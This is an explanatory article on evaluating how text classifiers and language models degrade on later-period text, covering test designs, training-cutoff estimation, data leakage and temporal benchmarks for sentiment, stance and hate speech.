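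The strongest current models still make occasional errors on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, some with images, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

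Some of the fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The stricter score does not show that the variants are harder than the original questions, and nobody designed the variants to fool a particular model. The score is useful because an automated system may need the right answer every time.

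The exam is not a classification test, and its scores are a poor estimate of how consistently a model would sort reviews, for two reasons. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, which makes the exam harder than a random selection of easy questions. Errors in visual perception also made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

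## How can a test isolate the effect of time?

The simplest temporal test compares one model's scores on texts from two periods, but the difference can reflect how hard the texts are as well as how outdated the model is. If a shop's classifier labels 85% of reviews from 2020 correctly but only 78% of those from 2025, the later reviews may be harder, and a newly trained classifier might also score 78% on them. If the later reviews are easier, an outdated model can keep its score, which hides the effect of its age.

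### Fixing the test period

Luu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the test period and varying the period of the training data. Every model then faces the same texts, so differences in difficulty cannot explain why one model scores higher than another. They also keep the training sets for each task at roughly the same size. Their macro F1 scores for predicting the party of US politicians from tweets form a small grid:

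| | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| Trained on 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The top row is the simple test, and it shows a fall of 43.0 points. The right-hand column is the test with a fixed period. On the same 2020 tweets, the older model scores 29.6 points less than the newer one. The remaining 13.4 points are the difference between the two models when each is tested on its own year. If S(a→b) is the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period b, then:

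S(2015→2015) − S(2015→2020) = [ S(2020→2020) − S(2015→2020) ] + [ S(2015→2015) − S(2020→2020) ]

43.0 = 29.6 + 13.4

The first bracket is the cost of old training data. The second mainly reflects how much harder the 2020 tweets are, although it would also be positive if the 2020 training tweets were less informative. The same calculation gives very different results for other tasks:

| Task | Periods compared | Fall of the old model | Cost of old training data | Harder test period |
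|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician | 2015, 2020 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 13.4 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 41.7 | 35.8 | 5.9 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–99, 2010–16 | 10.7 | 15.3 | −4.6 |
| Angle of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 1.0 | 7.4 | −6.4 |

In the last two rows, the later texts were easier, which hid part of the loss. On the last task, identifying which aspect of an issue an article emphasises, the simple test shows a loss of one point, but a model trained on recent articles would have scored 7.4 points higher.

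Fixing the test period does not remove the effect of class proportions. The balance of Republican and Democratic tweets reversed between 2015 and 2020, so the older model had learned the wrong proportions, which may account for part of the 29.6 points. Class proportions cannot explain the loss on the publisher task, because Luu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from the three publishers.

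Scores can also fall when the test data is older than the training data, so newer training data is not always better. The model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 45.8 on tweets from 2015. To summarise the grid, Luu and colleagues fit a straight line to the scores and report its slope, which is the average loss for each step in time between training and test data. This loss is 7.7 points per year for the party task and 0.3 for predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews.

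These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a shop would lose in practice, because each model was trained on reviews from a single period. A shop would normally keep its old labelled reviews and add new ones.

### Deterioration and adaptation

Agarwal and Nenkova argue that a single fixed test period cannot show whether a model gets worse over time. They distinguish deterioration, in which a fixed model scores lower on later texts, from adaptation, in which a model trained on more recent data scores higher on the same texts. Comparing scores along a row of the grid measures deterioration, and comparing them down a column measures adaptation.

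Eighteen years of Amazon reviews and 18 years of *New York Times* articles were divided into three-year periods. In the table below, the old model was trained on the first period and the retrained model on the second-to-last. Sentiment scores are F1 for negative reviews, and scores for classifying articles by newspaper section are macro F1.

| Task and model | Old model, second period | Old model, last period | Retrained model, last period |
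|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Newspaper section, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Review sentiment, no pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Newspaper section, no pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |

RoBERTa's sentiment score rose by 4.0 points over time, and retraining could have added another 5.0. A team that monitored only its own score would not have known about this further gain. On newspaper sections, RoBERTa deteriorated and benefited from retraining.

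The models without pretraining lost more accuracy over time and gained more from retraining. This helps explain why early studies, which mostly used such models, reported that classifiers become outdated quickly. The RoBERTa results are also dated, since the model is from 2019 and is far smaller than current language models.

Deterioration, as defined here, does not correct for the difficulty of the texts. In another experiment, RoBERTa models trained on tweets from different years had to find the names of people, places and organisations. None scored above 72.1 on any test year from 2015 to 2018, but all scored between 77.7 and 80.0 on 2019. The model trained on 2014 tweets appeared to improve by about ten points between 2015 and 2019, almost certainly because the 2019 tweets were easier.

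A team can use deterioration to estimate how its score will change if the model is left unchanged, and adaptation to estimate whether training on newer labels would help. Agarwal and Nenkova recommend reporting results for every combination of training and test periods, which covers both measures. They also advise developers to choose a model's settings using data from the training period, because a deployed model has no access to future data. In their experiments, choosing settings on data from the test year could exaggerate the benefit of retraining.

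### One split date or a moving one

A full grid requires many training runs. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five datasets, includes two procedures that need less training. In Eval-Fix, the developer trains a model on all the data from before a single split date, tests it on each later period, and reports the average and worst scores. In Eval-Stream, the developer moves the split date forward in steps, updating the model at each step and testing it on the next few periods. This is closer to how an organisation maintains a classifier.

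Two of the datasets contain text. In one, the model sorts *HuffPost* headlines into 11 news categories, and in the other it sorts the titles of research papers into 172 subjects. The table gives the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, under Eval-Fix:

| | Texts from the training period | Later texts | Later texts, after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
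| Paper titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

Comparing only the first two columns would repeat the flaw of the simple test. The third column provides a check by giving results on the same later texts for a model trained on all periods. Training on all periods recovers 7.7 of the 9.0 points lost on headlines and 6.2 of the 7.8 lost on paper titles, so most of the loss came from a lack of recent training data. The combined training set may also have been larger, which would explain some of the recovery.

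Yao and colleagues conclude that the check succeeded on every task, but one of their results is evidence against this. When models predicted hospital readmissions from diagnosis and treatment codes, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.3% on later patients. Training on all periods lowered it further, to 57.2%, so the check gives no evidence that old training data caused the fall to 61.3%.

The benchmark also gives little indication of how large temporal losses usually are. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of about 20%, but they selected datasets on which performance declines substantially over time. Losses are much smaller on other datasets. On the Yelp reviews that Luu and colleagues studied, a model trained on early reviews and one trained on 2019 reviews both had a macro F1 of 58.3 on 2019 reviews.

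### When the tester cannot retrain the model

All these designs need at least two models that differ only in the date of their training data. A team that prompts a vendor's model has no such pair. It cannot repeat the pretraining with newer text, and the vendor usually discloses only part of the training data. The team can still run the simple test, which compares reviews from before and after the training cutoff.

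A second model with a later cutoff offers a partial remedy. Suppose two models have the following accuracies:

| | Reviews from 2022 | Reviews from 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff in 2023 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| Model B, cutoff in 2025 | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

Both cutoffs are later than the 2022 reviews, but only model B's is later than the 2024 reviews. If we use B's fall of 4 points to estimate how much harder the 2024 reviews are, A's earlier cutoff might explain the other 3 points of its 7-point fall. The estimate assumes that harder reviews would lower both models' accuracy by the same amount. That may be wrong, because a newer model usually differs in size and training method as well as cutoff. Repeating the comparison with several pairs of models would make the result more convincing.

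If the shop has labelled reviews from both years, it can also train a separate small classifier on each year's reviews and test it on other reviews from the same year. If the later classifier scores lower than the earlier one by about as much as the large model's score fell, that would suggest that the later reviews are harder for any model.

### Finding the training cutoff

Both comparisons of prompted models require the tester to know the training cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *LLMLagBench* by asking models about dated news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn some of them into about 8,400 questions. They then kept the 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when a particular actor died. This gives about seven questions per week.

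Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 according to how well it matches the correct one. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score drops abruptly, without assuming in advance how many such dates there are. The results often disagree with what developers declare and with what the models answer when asked for their own cutoff:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Estimated drops |
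|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |

The developer's date and the estimate can both be right. OpenAI may have included some text from as late as July 2024 in gpt-oss-120b's training data, but too little for the model to answer questions about most events after September 2023. A drop in accuracy can also reflect how the developer trained the model to behave. Some models refuse questions about recent events even if their training data covers those events, so Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately.

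One proposed explanation for two drops in one model is that they correspond to different stages of training. However, 11 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine developers each ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. The models may share a collection of web text that becomes sparse at that point, or the benchmark's questions may become harder then.

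A model can also have different effective cutoffs for different kinds of text. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Pęzik and colleagues, found that newer web crawls contain a lot of outdated content and that developers' filters miss many duplicates. A model trained on a 2024 crawl may therefore have read mostly older pages. The benchmark's questions come from British and American news outlets, so a cutoff estimate that is accurate for news may be wrong for product reviews.

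The publication date of a dataset is an equally unreliable guide. The Amazon collection that Agarwal and Nenkova used came out in 2019 but contains reviews from as early as 2001. A model with a 2018 cutoff is older than the dataset, but its training data could include almost all of the reviews, taken from Amazon's website. A tester should therefore sort texts by when they were written and leave out those written between the earliest estimated drop and the model's release. A downloadable model can't have been trained on text written after its release, but a vendor can later update a model that it offers only as an online service.

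### Test items in the training data

If the test texts were in a model's pretraining data, its score partly measures memory. This risk is higher for product reviews, because websites print the star rating next to the text and the pretraining data can include both. The score would then be lower on reviews written after the training cutoff, even if customers wrote exactly as before.

Leakage also occurs within a single dataset. Verma (*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, 2026) audited a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. With a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates before splitting lowered one classifier's F1 by 0.7 points.

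Few developers publish their pretraining data, so researchers often treat lower scores on material from after a model's cutoff as a sign of leakage. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference with two kinds of questions about the same mathematics and physics papers. For the first kind, the model had to fill in words removed from a paper's abstract. On one set of papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those from after their cutoff. For the second kind, a language model turned theorems from the papers into problems that need several steps of reasoning. On 1,643 of these problems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher when the source paper came from after their cutoff.

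The two kinds of questions require different skills, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Two further experiments come closer, because a language model rewrote existing questions without changing the answers. On programming problems, rewriting removed the clear fall that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown after their cutoffs. On multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, the change in accuracy after the cutoff was:

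| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

About two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's drop in accuracy remained. This is unsurprising, because a model without information about an event cannot identify it, however the text is worded.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization in OLMo2-7B, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The model was trained on all 40 papers, so a steady score on rewritten questions does not mean that the test is free of leakage.

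These experiments covered question answering and programming. The method is harder to apply to text classification, because a language model that rewrites the 2025 reviews in standard prose may also remove the new expressions that made them hard to classify. If accuracy no longer falls after the rewriting, the original fall could have come from either memory of the old reviews or unfamiliar language in the new ones.

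The separate scores can help tell these explanations apart. If rewriting mainly lowers accuracy on the old reviews, the model probably memorized their wording. If it mainly raises accuracy on the new reviews, new language is the more likely explanation. The shop would still have to check that the labels are correct for the rewritten reviews.

### Class proportions, thresholds and topics

Even with clean data and known dates, F1 can fall over time because one class has become rarer. Verma measured how much of the fall this explains for four linear classifiers based on word frequencies and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, but did not test a prompted large language model.

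The news collection contains real articles from one news agency, Reuters, and fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma split it into training and test sets in three ways. The first split was random, the second put earlier articles in the training set and later ones in the test set, and the third used different topics for each set. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the test set in the random split, 11.3% in the split by date and 11.9% in the split by topic.

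To correct for this, Verma kept all the fake articles in a test set and drew real ones at random until the share of fakes was again 46.1%. The later test set had 7,361 articles, of which about 830 were fake, so each draw needed about 970 real ones. The matched F1 in the table is the average over 20 draws. The linear model is the one that did best on the validation data.

| Model | Test articles | F1 for fake news | Matched F1 | Macro recall |
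|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Linear | Later | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Linear | New topics | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| DistilBERT | Random | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT | Later | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT | New topics | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.613 |

The linear model's small loss on later articles came entirely from the change in class proportions. On new topics, matching the proportions removed most of the loss, but 4.8 points remained. Macro recall, which does not depend on class proportions, supports the same conclusion without resampling.

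Part of the remaining loss on new topics comes from the threshold, the score above which a classifier labels an article fake. DistilBERT's threshold was so low that the model labelled almost every article fake, and only 15% of the articles it flagged were fake. With the best threshold, its F1 would have been 0.802 instead of 0.259, and the linear model's would have been 0.889 instead of 0.807. The higher scores are upper limits, because finding the best threshold requires the correct labels of the test articles.

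Verma also reports average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks fake articles above real ones. Average precision depends on class proportions, since a random ranking scores the share of fake articles, so Verma is not quite right to describe the 5.2-point fall on new topics as unaffected by them. Comparing the two shifted tests is fairer because they have almost the same share of fake articles. The linear model's average precision was 0.996 on later articles and 0.948 on new topics, so topic shift was still much more damaging.

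The classifiers probably handled later articles well because they had learned to recognise publishers. The strongest signs of a real article included Reuters conventions such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video" and "featured image" were signs of a fake one. Most of the articles date from 2016 and 2017, and the publishers' styles changed little in that time. A temporal test that covers a short period and uses the same sources cannot reveal when a classifier relies on cues like these.

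Testing on new topics exposed the loss of accuracy, but that split also changed which sections and outlets the articles came from, so topic may not be the only cause. Testing on held-out articles from the training topics did not reveal the loss, since DistilBERT's F1 there was 0.9995. When Verma tested the classifiers on short political statements from a different collection, all of them were less accurate than if they had labelled every statement real.

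## How much do language models lose on text from a later period?

In published tests, language models usually lose between zero and ten points of macro F1 on text written two to eight years after their labelled data. Larger losses, such as the 43-point loss on politicians' tweets, are unusual. Part of the typical loss has little to do with a model's age. Many test sets contain only about 1,000 texts per period, so chance can move a score by several points, and later texts often differ from earlier ones in difficulty or class proportions.

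The loss also depends on the task. Product review classifiers tend to stay accurate for years, while classifiers of opinions on controversial public issues lose more accuracy.

### Some kinds of text change faster than others

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, trained classifiers on each year of three collections and tested them on every year. They averaged the scores by the gap between training year and test year, so the result for a two-year gap includes training on 2014 and testing on 2016, training on 2015 and testing on 2017, and so on. Within each collection, every year had the same number of texts and the same class proportions, so neither could cause a loss.

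| Collection | Years | Classes | Five years after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about gender equality | 2014–2019 | Supports or opposes | Best model loses more than 10% |
| General tweets | 2013–2020 | Positive or negative | Modest loss |
| Amazon book reviews | 2000–2018 | Five stars or one star | Stable or slightly better |

Changes in vocabulary help explain the difference. About 60% of the distinct words in the tweet collections appeared in only one year, and the gender equality tweets had especially large shares of words coming into or going out of use. Book reviewers mostly kept using the same words. Their vocabulary also shrank over time, which may have made later reviews easier to classify.

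On both tweet collections, scores fell on older tweets as well as newer ones. The best model for gender equality lost more than 15% on tweets five years older than its training data. This suggests that distance in time caused the loss, since harder tweets in later years would not explain a loss on earlier ones. But the data cover only six years, so each five-year figure comes from a single pair of years and the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

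The loss depended more on the text than on the model. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which represent a word differently depending on its sentence, scored higher than older methods that give each word one fixed representation. But all of them declined in a similar pattern, and the model that did best on text from the year it was trained on generally stayed ahead in other years.

Alkhalifa and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no new labels. The most consistent one compares the vocabularies of the two periods:

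familiarity = distinct words found in both periods / distinct words found only in the new period

The measure's correlation with macro F1 was between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three collections, so it accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in scores. A low value is a good reason to label some recent texts, but the measure can't replace labeled texts.

### Sentiment in tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021

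The 2023 LongEval competition used general tweets. Teams received about 50,000 tweets from 2014 to 2016, with positive or negative labels inferred from emojis (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023, *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab on Longitudinal Evaluation*). People labelled the three test sets, which had 908 tweets each. The table gives macro F1 and the relative drop from 2016.

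| Entry | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | Drop to 2018 | Drop to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (T5) | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 8.7% | 5.5% |
| Organisers' baseline (RoBERTa) | 74.6 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| Ninalga | 72.5 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Team saroyehun | 72.0 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Team pakapro | 50.3 | 46.5 | 49.1 | 7.6% | 2.4% |

All five entries lost accuracy on text from 2018, but three of them scored higher on text from 2021 than on text from 2018. If the loss depended only on how much time had passed, the 2021 scores should have been the lowest.

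The entry in the last row has a macro F1 of about 50, which is roughly what random guessing achieves with two classes of similar size. Its score still dropped by 7.6% in 2018, more than Ninalga's, which shows how much chance can contribute. If macro F1 behaves roughly like accuracy here, the 95% interval for the winner's loss is 2 to 11 points in 2018 and about 0 to 8 points in 2021.

Results also varied between models of the same type. In *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, the winning team, Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023), fine-tuned their own RoBERTa. Its performance dropped 5.5% by 2021, less than half the drop of the organisers' RoBERTa. If two methods are compared using only one training run of each, the worse method could easily appear better.

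### Fine-tuned, few-shot and zero-shot models

Medina-Alias and Şimşek fine-tuned RoBERTa, T5 and a small version of GPT-3 on the training tweets. They compared these with the largest GPT-3, which they prompted with an instruction alone and with an instruction plus 15 labelled tweets (few-shot prompting). The first column below shows results on a practice set, which had emoji labels like the training data.

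| Model | 2016, emoji labels | 2016, human labels | 2018, human labels | 2021, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.5 |
| T5 base, fine-tuned | 79.1 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa base, fine-tuned | 78.8 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3 davinci, few-shot | 74.6 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci, zero-shot | 71.8 | 70.6 | 63.2 | 64.7 |

The fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 10.3 points lower on human-labelled tweets from 2016 than on emoji-labelled ones from the same year, and another 4.5 points lower on tweets from 2021. For the fine-tuned models, the change in labels lowered scores more than five years of language change did. The zero-shot model, which had never seen the emoji labels, lost only 1.2 points when the labels changed. The fine-tuned models probably learned to predict which tweets attract a happy or sad emoji, and people judge sentiment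 somewhat differently.

The zero-shot model, GPT-3, had the largest average relative drop, at 9.4%, compared with 5.8% to 7.1% for the fine-tuned models in the table. This is surprising because it had no labelled tweets from 2016 that could become outdated. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its pretraining text probably covers both 2016 and 2018, and its loss of 7.4 points between those years suggests that the 2018 tweets were harder. The fine-tuned models lost 3.8 to 6.4 points over the same interval, so there is no sign that their older labels added to their loss.

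The zero-shot model also often answered "neutral", although the task had only two classes. If the 2018 tweets expressed weaker sentiment, the model may have given this unusable answer more often, which would account for some of its loss in accuracy.

Larger models didn't reliably lose less on later text. The larger versions of T5 and the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored higher than the smaller ones in every period, and their average drops were slightly smaller. The larger RoBERTa scored higher than the smaller one in 2016 and 2018 but lower in 2021, and its average drop was 8.4%, compared with 6.7% for the smaller one.

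Medina-Alias and Şimşek found that T5 needed only a few hundred training steps and that further training lowered its scores on later tweets. They think the extra training made the model lose useful information from pretraining. But the extra training also fits the model more closely to emoji labels, which would lower its score on human-labelled sets from any year.

New vocabulary does not explain the scores very well either. T5 scored higher on the 2021 tweets than on those from 2018, even though the word frequencies of the 2021 tweets differed most from those of the 2016 practice tweets. The share of tweets about news was also higher in 2021, at 8.4% compared with 4.5% in the 2016 test set, probably because of COVID-19.

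### Adding the year to the text

Ninalga's entry put the year in front of each tweet, as in "year: 2018 text: I really do enjoy being single", so that the model could use it in classification. In principle, a model could then learn that a phrase was a compliment in one year and an insult in another. Changing the year in this example from 2018 to 2023 lowered the model's score for "positive" from 0.510 to 0.495, which changed the label. Both scores are close to 0.5, so the example is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about 2023.

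A year in the input is of limited use if the labelled tweets all come from before 2017. Ninalga therefore had one model label newer tweets and trained a second model on those labels. The variants differed in whether the program randomly changed the years on these tweets, and whether the second model then went back to the original labelled data:

| Training | Macro F1 on 2021 tweets |
|---|---|
| Original labels only | 66.0 |
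| Machine-labelled tweets | 69.2 |
| Machine-labelled tweets, then original labels | 67.3 |
| Machine-labelled tweets with changed years | 66.5 |
| The same, then original labels | 67.2 |

The best result on the 2021 tweets came from training on machine-labelled recent tweets without changing their dates. With 908 tweets, the differences could be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't list a version without the year, so it can't show whether adding the year helps.

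### Opinions about climate change

In 2024 the competition moved to stance detection, deciding what position a text takes on an issue. The classes were belief in man-made climate change, denial of it and neutrality. No team submitted an entry, so the only results are the organisers' baselines. Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues (2024), in *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab on Longitudinal Evaluation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on 35,739 tweets from 2009 to 2011 and tested them on 1,074 tweets from each of three periods. They also tried further pretraining the models to fill in hidden words in unlabelled climate tweets from up to 2019.

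| Model | 2011 | 2015 | 2018–19 | Loss by 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 9.7 points |
| RoBERTa, further pretraining | 62.3 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 7.1 points |
| BERT | 61.4 | 56.9 | 53.6 | 7.8 points |
| BERT, further pretraining | 60.0 | 57.1 | 54.0 | 6.0 points |

These scores fall steadily, unlike the sentiment scores, and the losses by 2018–19 are much larger than chance would explain. A loss of 9.7 points is also large relative to a starting score of 62.6 on a three-class task. One plausible reason is that the debate changed between 2011 and 2019, so later tweets express belief or denial in terms that were rare in the training data.

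Further pretraining raised RoBERTa's score on later tweets by 3.6 points for 2015 and 2.3 points for 2018–19, but it made almost no difference to BERT's. BERT's loss shrank mainly because its score on the 2011 tweets was 1.4 points lower after further pretraining. The organisers tested several stages of pretraining and reported the best, so RoBERTa's gains may be slightly overstated. They also give RoBERTa's average relative drop as 26.3%, but that is the sum of its two drops, and the average is 13.1%.

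### Does GPT-4o get worse at finding hate speech?

*Hatevolution* covers newer models and a task in which language changes quickly. It tested 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and asked the general-purpose ones to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic". The main score is the yearly macro F1, averaged over the six years. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.71. FLAN-T5-xl, a much smaller open model, scored 0.68, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.54.

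GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts from 2022. Most other models also did worse on later hateful posts and better on later non-hateful ones. *Hatevolution* attributes this to models relying on older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" used to mean only ham but is now also a political insult in Britain.

A change in class proportions would produce the same pattern, as it did for the spam filter whose error rates never changed. The paper does not list the proportions for each year, but its scores reveal them. If p is the share of non-hateful posts, a model that never answers "toxic" has this F1 on non-hateful posts:

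F1 = 2p / (1 + p), and therefore p = F1 / (2 − F1)

FLAN-T5-small, the smallest model in its family, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, so it almost certainly never or hardly ever output "toxic". Its F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.671 to 0.828, which implies that the share of non-hateful posts rose from about 50% to 71%.

With the proportions known, GPT-4o's two F1 scores are enough to recover its error rates. Let e be the share of all posts that it labels wrongly. For either class, the share of all posts that belong to the class and receive the correct label is:

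correct = (e / 2) × F1 / (1 − F1)

In 2017 this gives 1.6e for hateful posts and 1.4e for non-hateful ones. Together with the errors they must add up to 1, so 4e = 1 and e = 0.25. GPT-4o therefore correctly labelled hateful posts that made up 40% of the whole set. Hateful posts made up 49.5%, so it found 81% of them. The same steps for each year give:

| Year | Hateful share of posts | F1 on hateful posts | Hateful posts found | Non-hateful posts flagged |
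|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 81% | 31% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 88% | 36% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 87% | 36% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 81% | 34% |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 85% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 81% | 36% |

GPT-4o correctly identified the same share of the hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. If its error rates had stayed as they were in 2017, the change in class proportions alone would have lowered its F1 to 0.64, which accounts for about 12 or 13 of the 16 points it lost. The rest comes from a rise in the false-alarm rate between 2017 and 2018, which may be due to chance. The 2017 false-alarm rate was estimated from only about 60 non-hateful posts, and its 95% interval runs from 20% to 43%.

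This calculation uses published scores, and counting the dataset's labels by year would be a better check. The scores of OpenAI's Moderation API, another model in the study, support the calculation. They are consistent with 120 posts from 2017, including 60 hateful ones, and 719 posts from 2022, including 211 to 215 hateful ones.

Other models show the same pattern. Google's Perspective API found 35% of hateful posts in 2017 and 34% in 2022, but its F1 on them fell from 0.49 to 0.44. mT0-large, the paper's own example of decline, found roughly half of the hateful posts in both years, but its F1 on them fell from 0.50 to 0.38.

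The test also provides little evidence about how models handle text written after their training. All of the posts were written before GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. Recent usage in the posts could have caused errors only if GPT-4o's training text contained too few examples of it.

### Rankings and adversarial training

*Hatevolution* also tests whether models that do well on ordinary hate speech benchmarks, which ignore dates, do well on the dated posts. It reports slightly negative correlations, from −0.15 to −0.28, between the rankings on four such benchmarks and the ranking on the dated posts. But ranking the 20 models by the scores in its tables gives correlations between +0.66 and +0.75. The same method gives a correlation of 0.93 between two of the ordinary benchmarks, HateCheck and Dynabench, where the paper reports 0.39. The paper's calculation probably contains an error,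 and the models that did well on the ordinary benchmarks generally did well on the dated posts too.

Four of the models are RoBERTa classifiers from successive rounds of adversarial training, in which people wrote examples to fool the current model. The later rounds improved performance on Dynabench, which consists of such examples, with macro F1 rising from 0.58 for the first-round model to 0.81 for the fourth. They did not improve performance on the ordinary Reddit posts from different years, where the first-round model scored 0.60 and the later three between 0.55 and 0.59.

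### Replacing an old word with a new one

To isolate the effect of new words, *Hatevolution* uses 341 sentence pairs in which a word that emerged between 2020 and 2023 replaces an older one with the same meaning. Three annotators labelled the sentences as hateful or not. The replacement should not change the label, so the paper reports how often it changes each model's label.

GPT-4o changed its answer on 9.4% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 14.9% and Perspective on 2.9%. GPT-4o's rate was 11.4% for words built from existing ones, such as "doomscrolling", 8.5% for old words with new meanings, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel car, and 6.5% for new terms, such as "long covid". GPT-4o changed only about 32 answers in total, so the differences between these types of words could easily be due to chance.

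The 9.4% is probably an overestimate of how much new words matter. Replacing a word with a familiar synonym can also flip a label, and the experiment didn't measure how often that happens. GPT-4o's rate was no higher for words from 2022 (9.0%) than for words from 2020 (10.4%), although the older words presumably appeared more often in its training data.

Few of the flips can have involved missed hate speech, because only around 20 of the 341 sentences were hateful. This estimate comes from the models that labelled every sentence non-hateful. Their macro F1 was about 0.485, which implies that some 94% of the sentences were not hateful. Most of GPT-4o's flips were therefore probably false alarms that appeared or disappeared. New slang may lead a platform to remove some posts wrongly, but the test is too small to show whether it also causes more hateful posts to be missed.

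### Ten years of Persian tweets

A larger and more even sample would avoid some of these problems. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. They chose half of each year's tweets at random. For the other half, they used an existing classifier to estimate how likely each tweet was to be hateful, and drew 50 tweets from each of ten probability bands. Three native speakers then labelled every tweet, and 31% were hateful.

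Current methods for detecting Persian hate speech reached an F1 of 79% on this set. Bokaei and colleagues call this moderate, "especially with samples from earlier years". Earlier Persian datasets with known dates start in 2015 or 2020, so a classifier trained on them would have seen few or no labelled tweets from 2013 and 2014. This would resemble the gender equality result, where classifiers also lost accuracy on tweets older than their training data.

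The sampling gives each year the same number of tweets, which makes the years easier to compare than in the Reddit data. But it does not hold the share of hateful tweets constant, so comparing F1 between years still requires knowing each year's share. The set also contains more borderline and hateful tweets than a random sample would, so a platform should not expect the same F1 on its ordinary traffic.

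### Claims about events after the training cutoff

News creates a different problem because skill with language doesn't give a model facts about last week's events. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *LiveFact*, a test of fake news detection that they update monthly with recent events. The first edition covers 737 events from November 2025. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about them, which people checked and labelled as real, fake or ambiguous.

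Each claim comes with evidence that was available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after it. The test has two modes. In one, the correct label is whatever eventually turned out to be true. In the other, it is what a person could conclude from the evidence so far, so the correct label for the same claim can change within a week:

| Evidence available | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
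|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The best of 22 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 72.4%. When Xu and colleagues asked for the eventual truth, scores were lower when the models saw the earliest evidence. When they instead asked for a judgement based on the evidence, the stronger models recovered much of that loss by answering "ambiguous".

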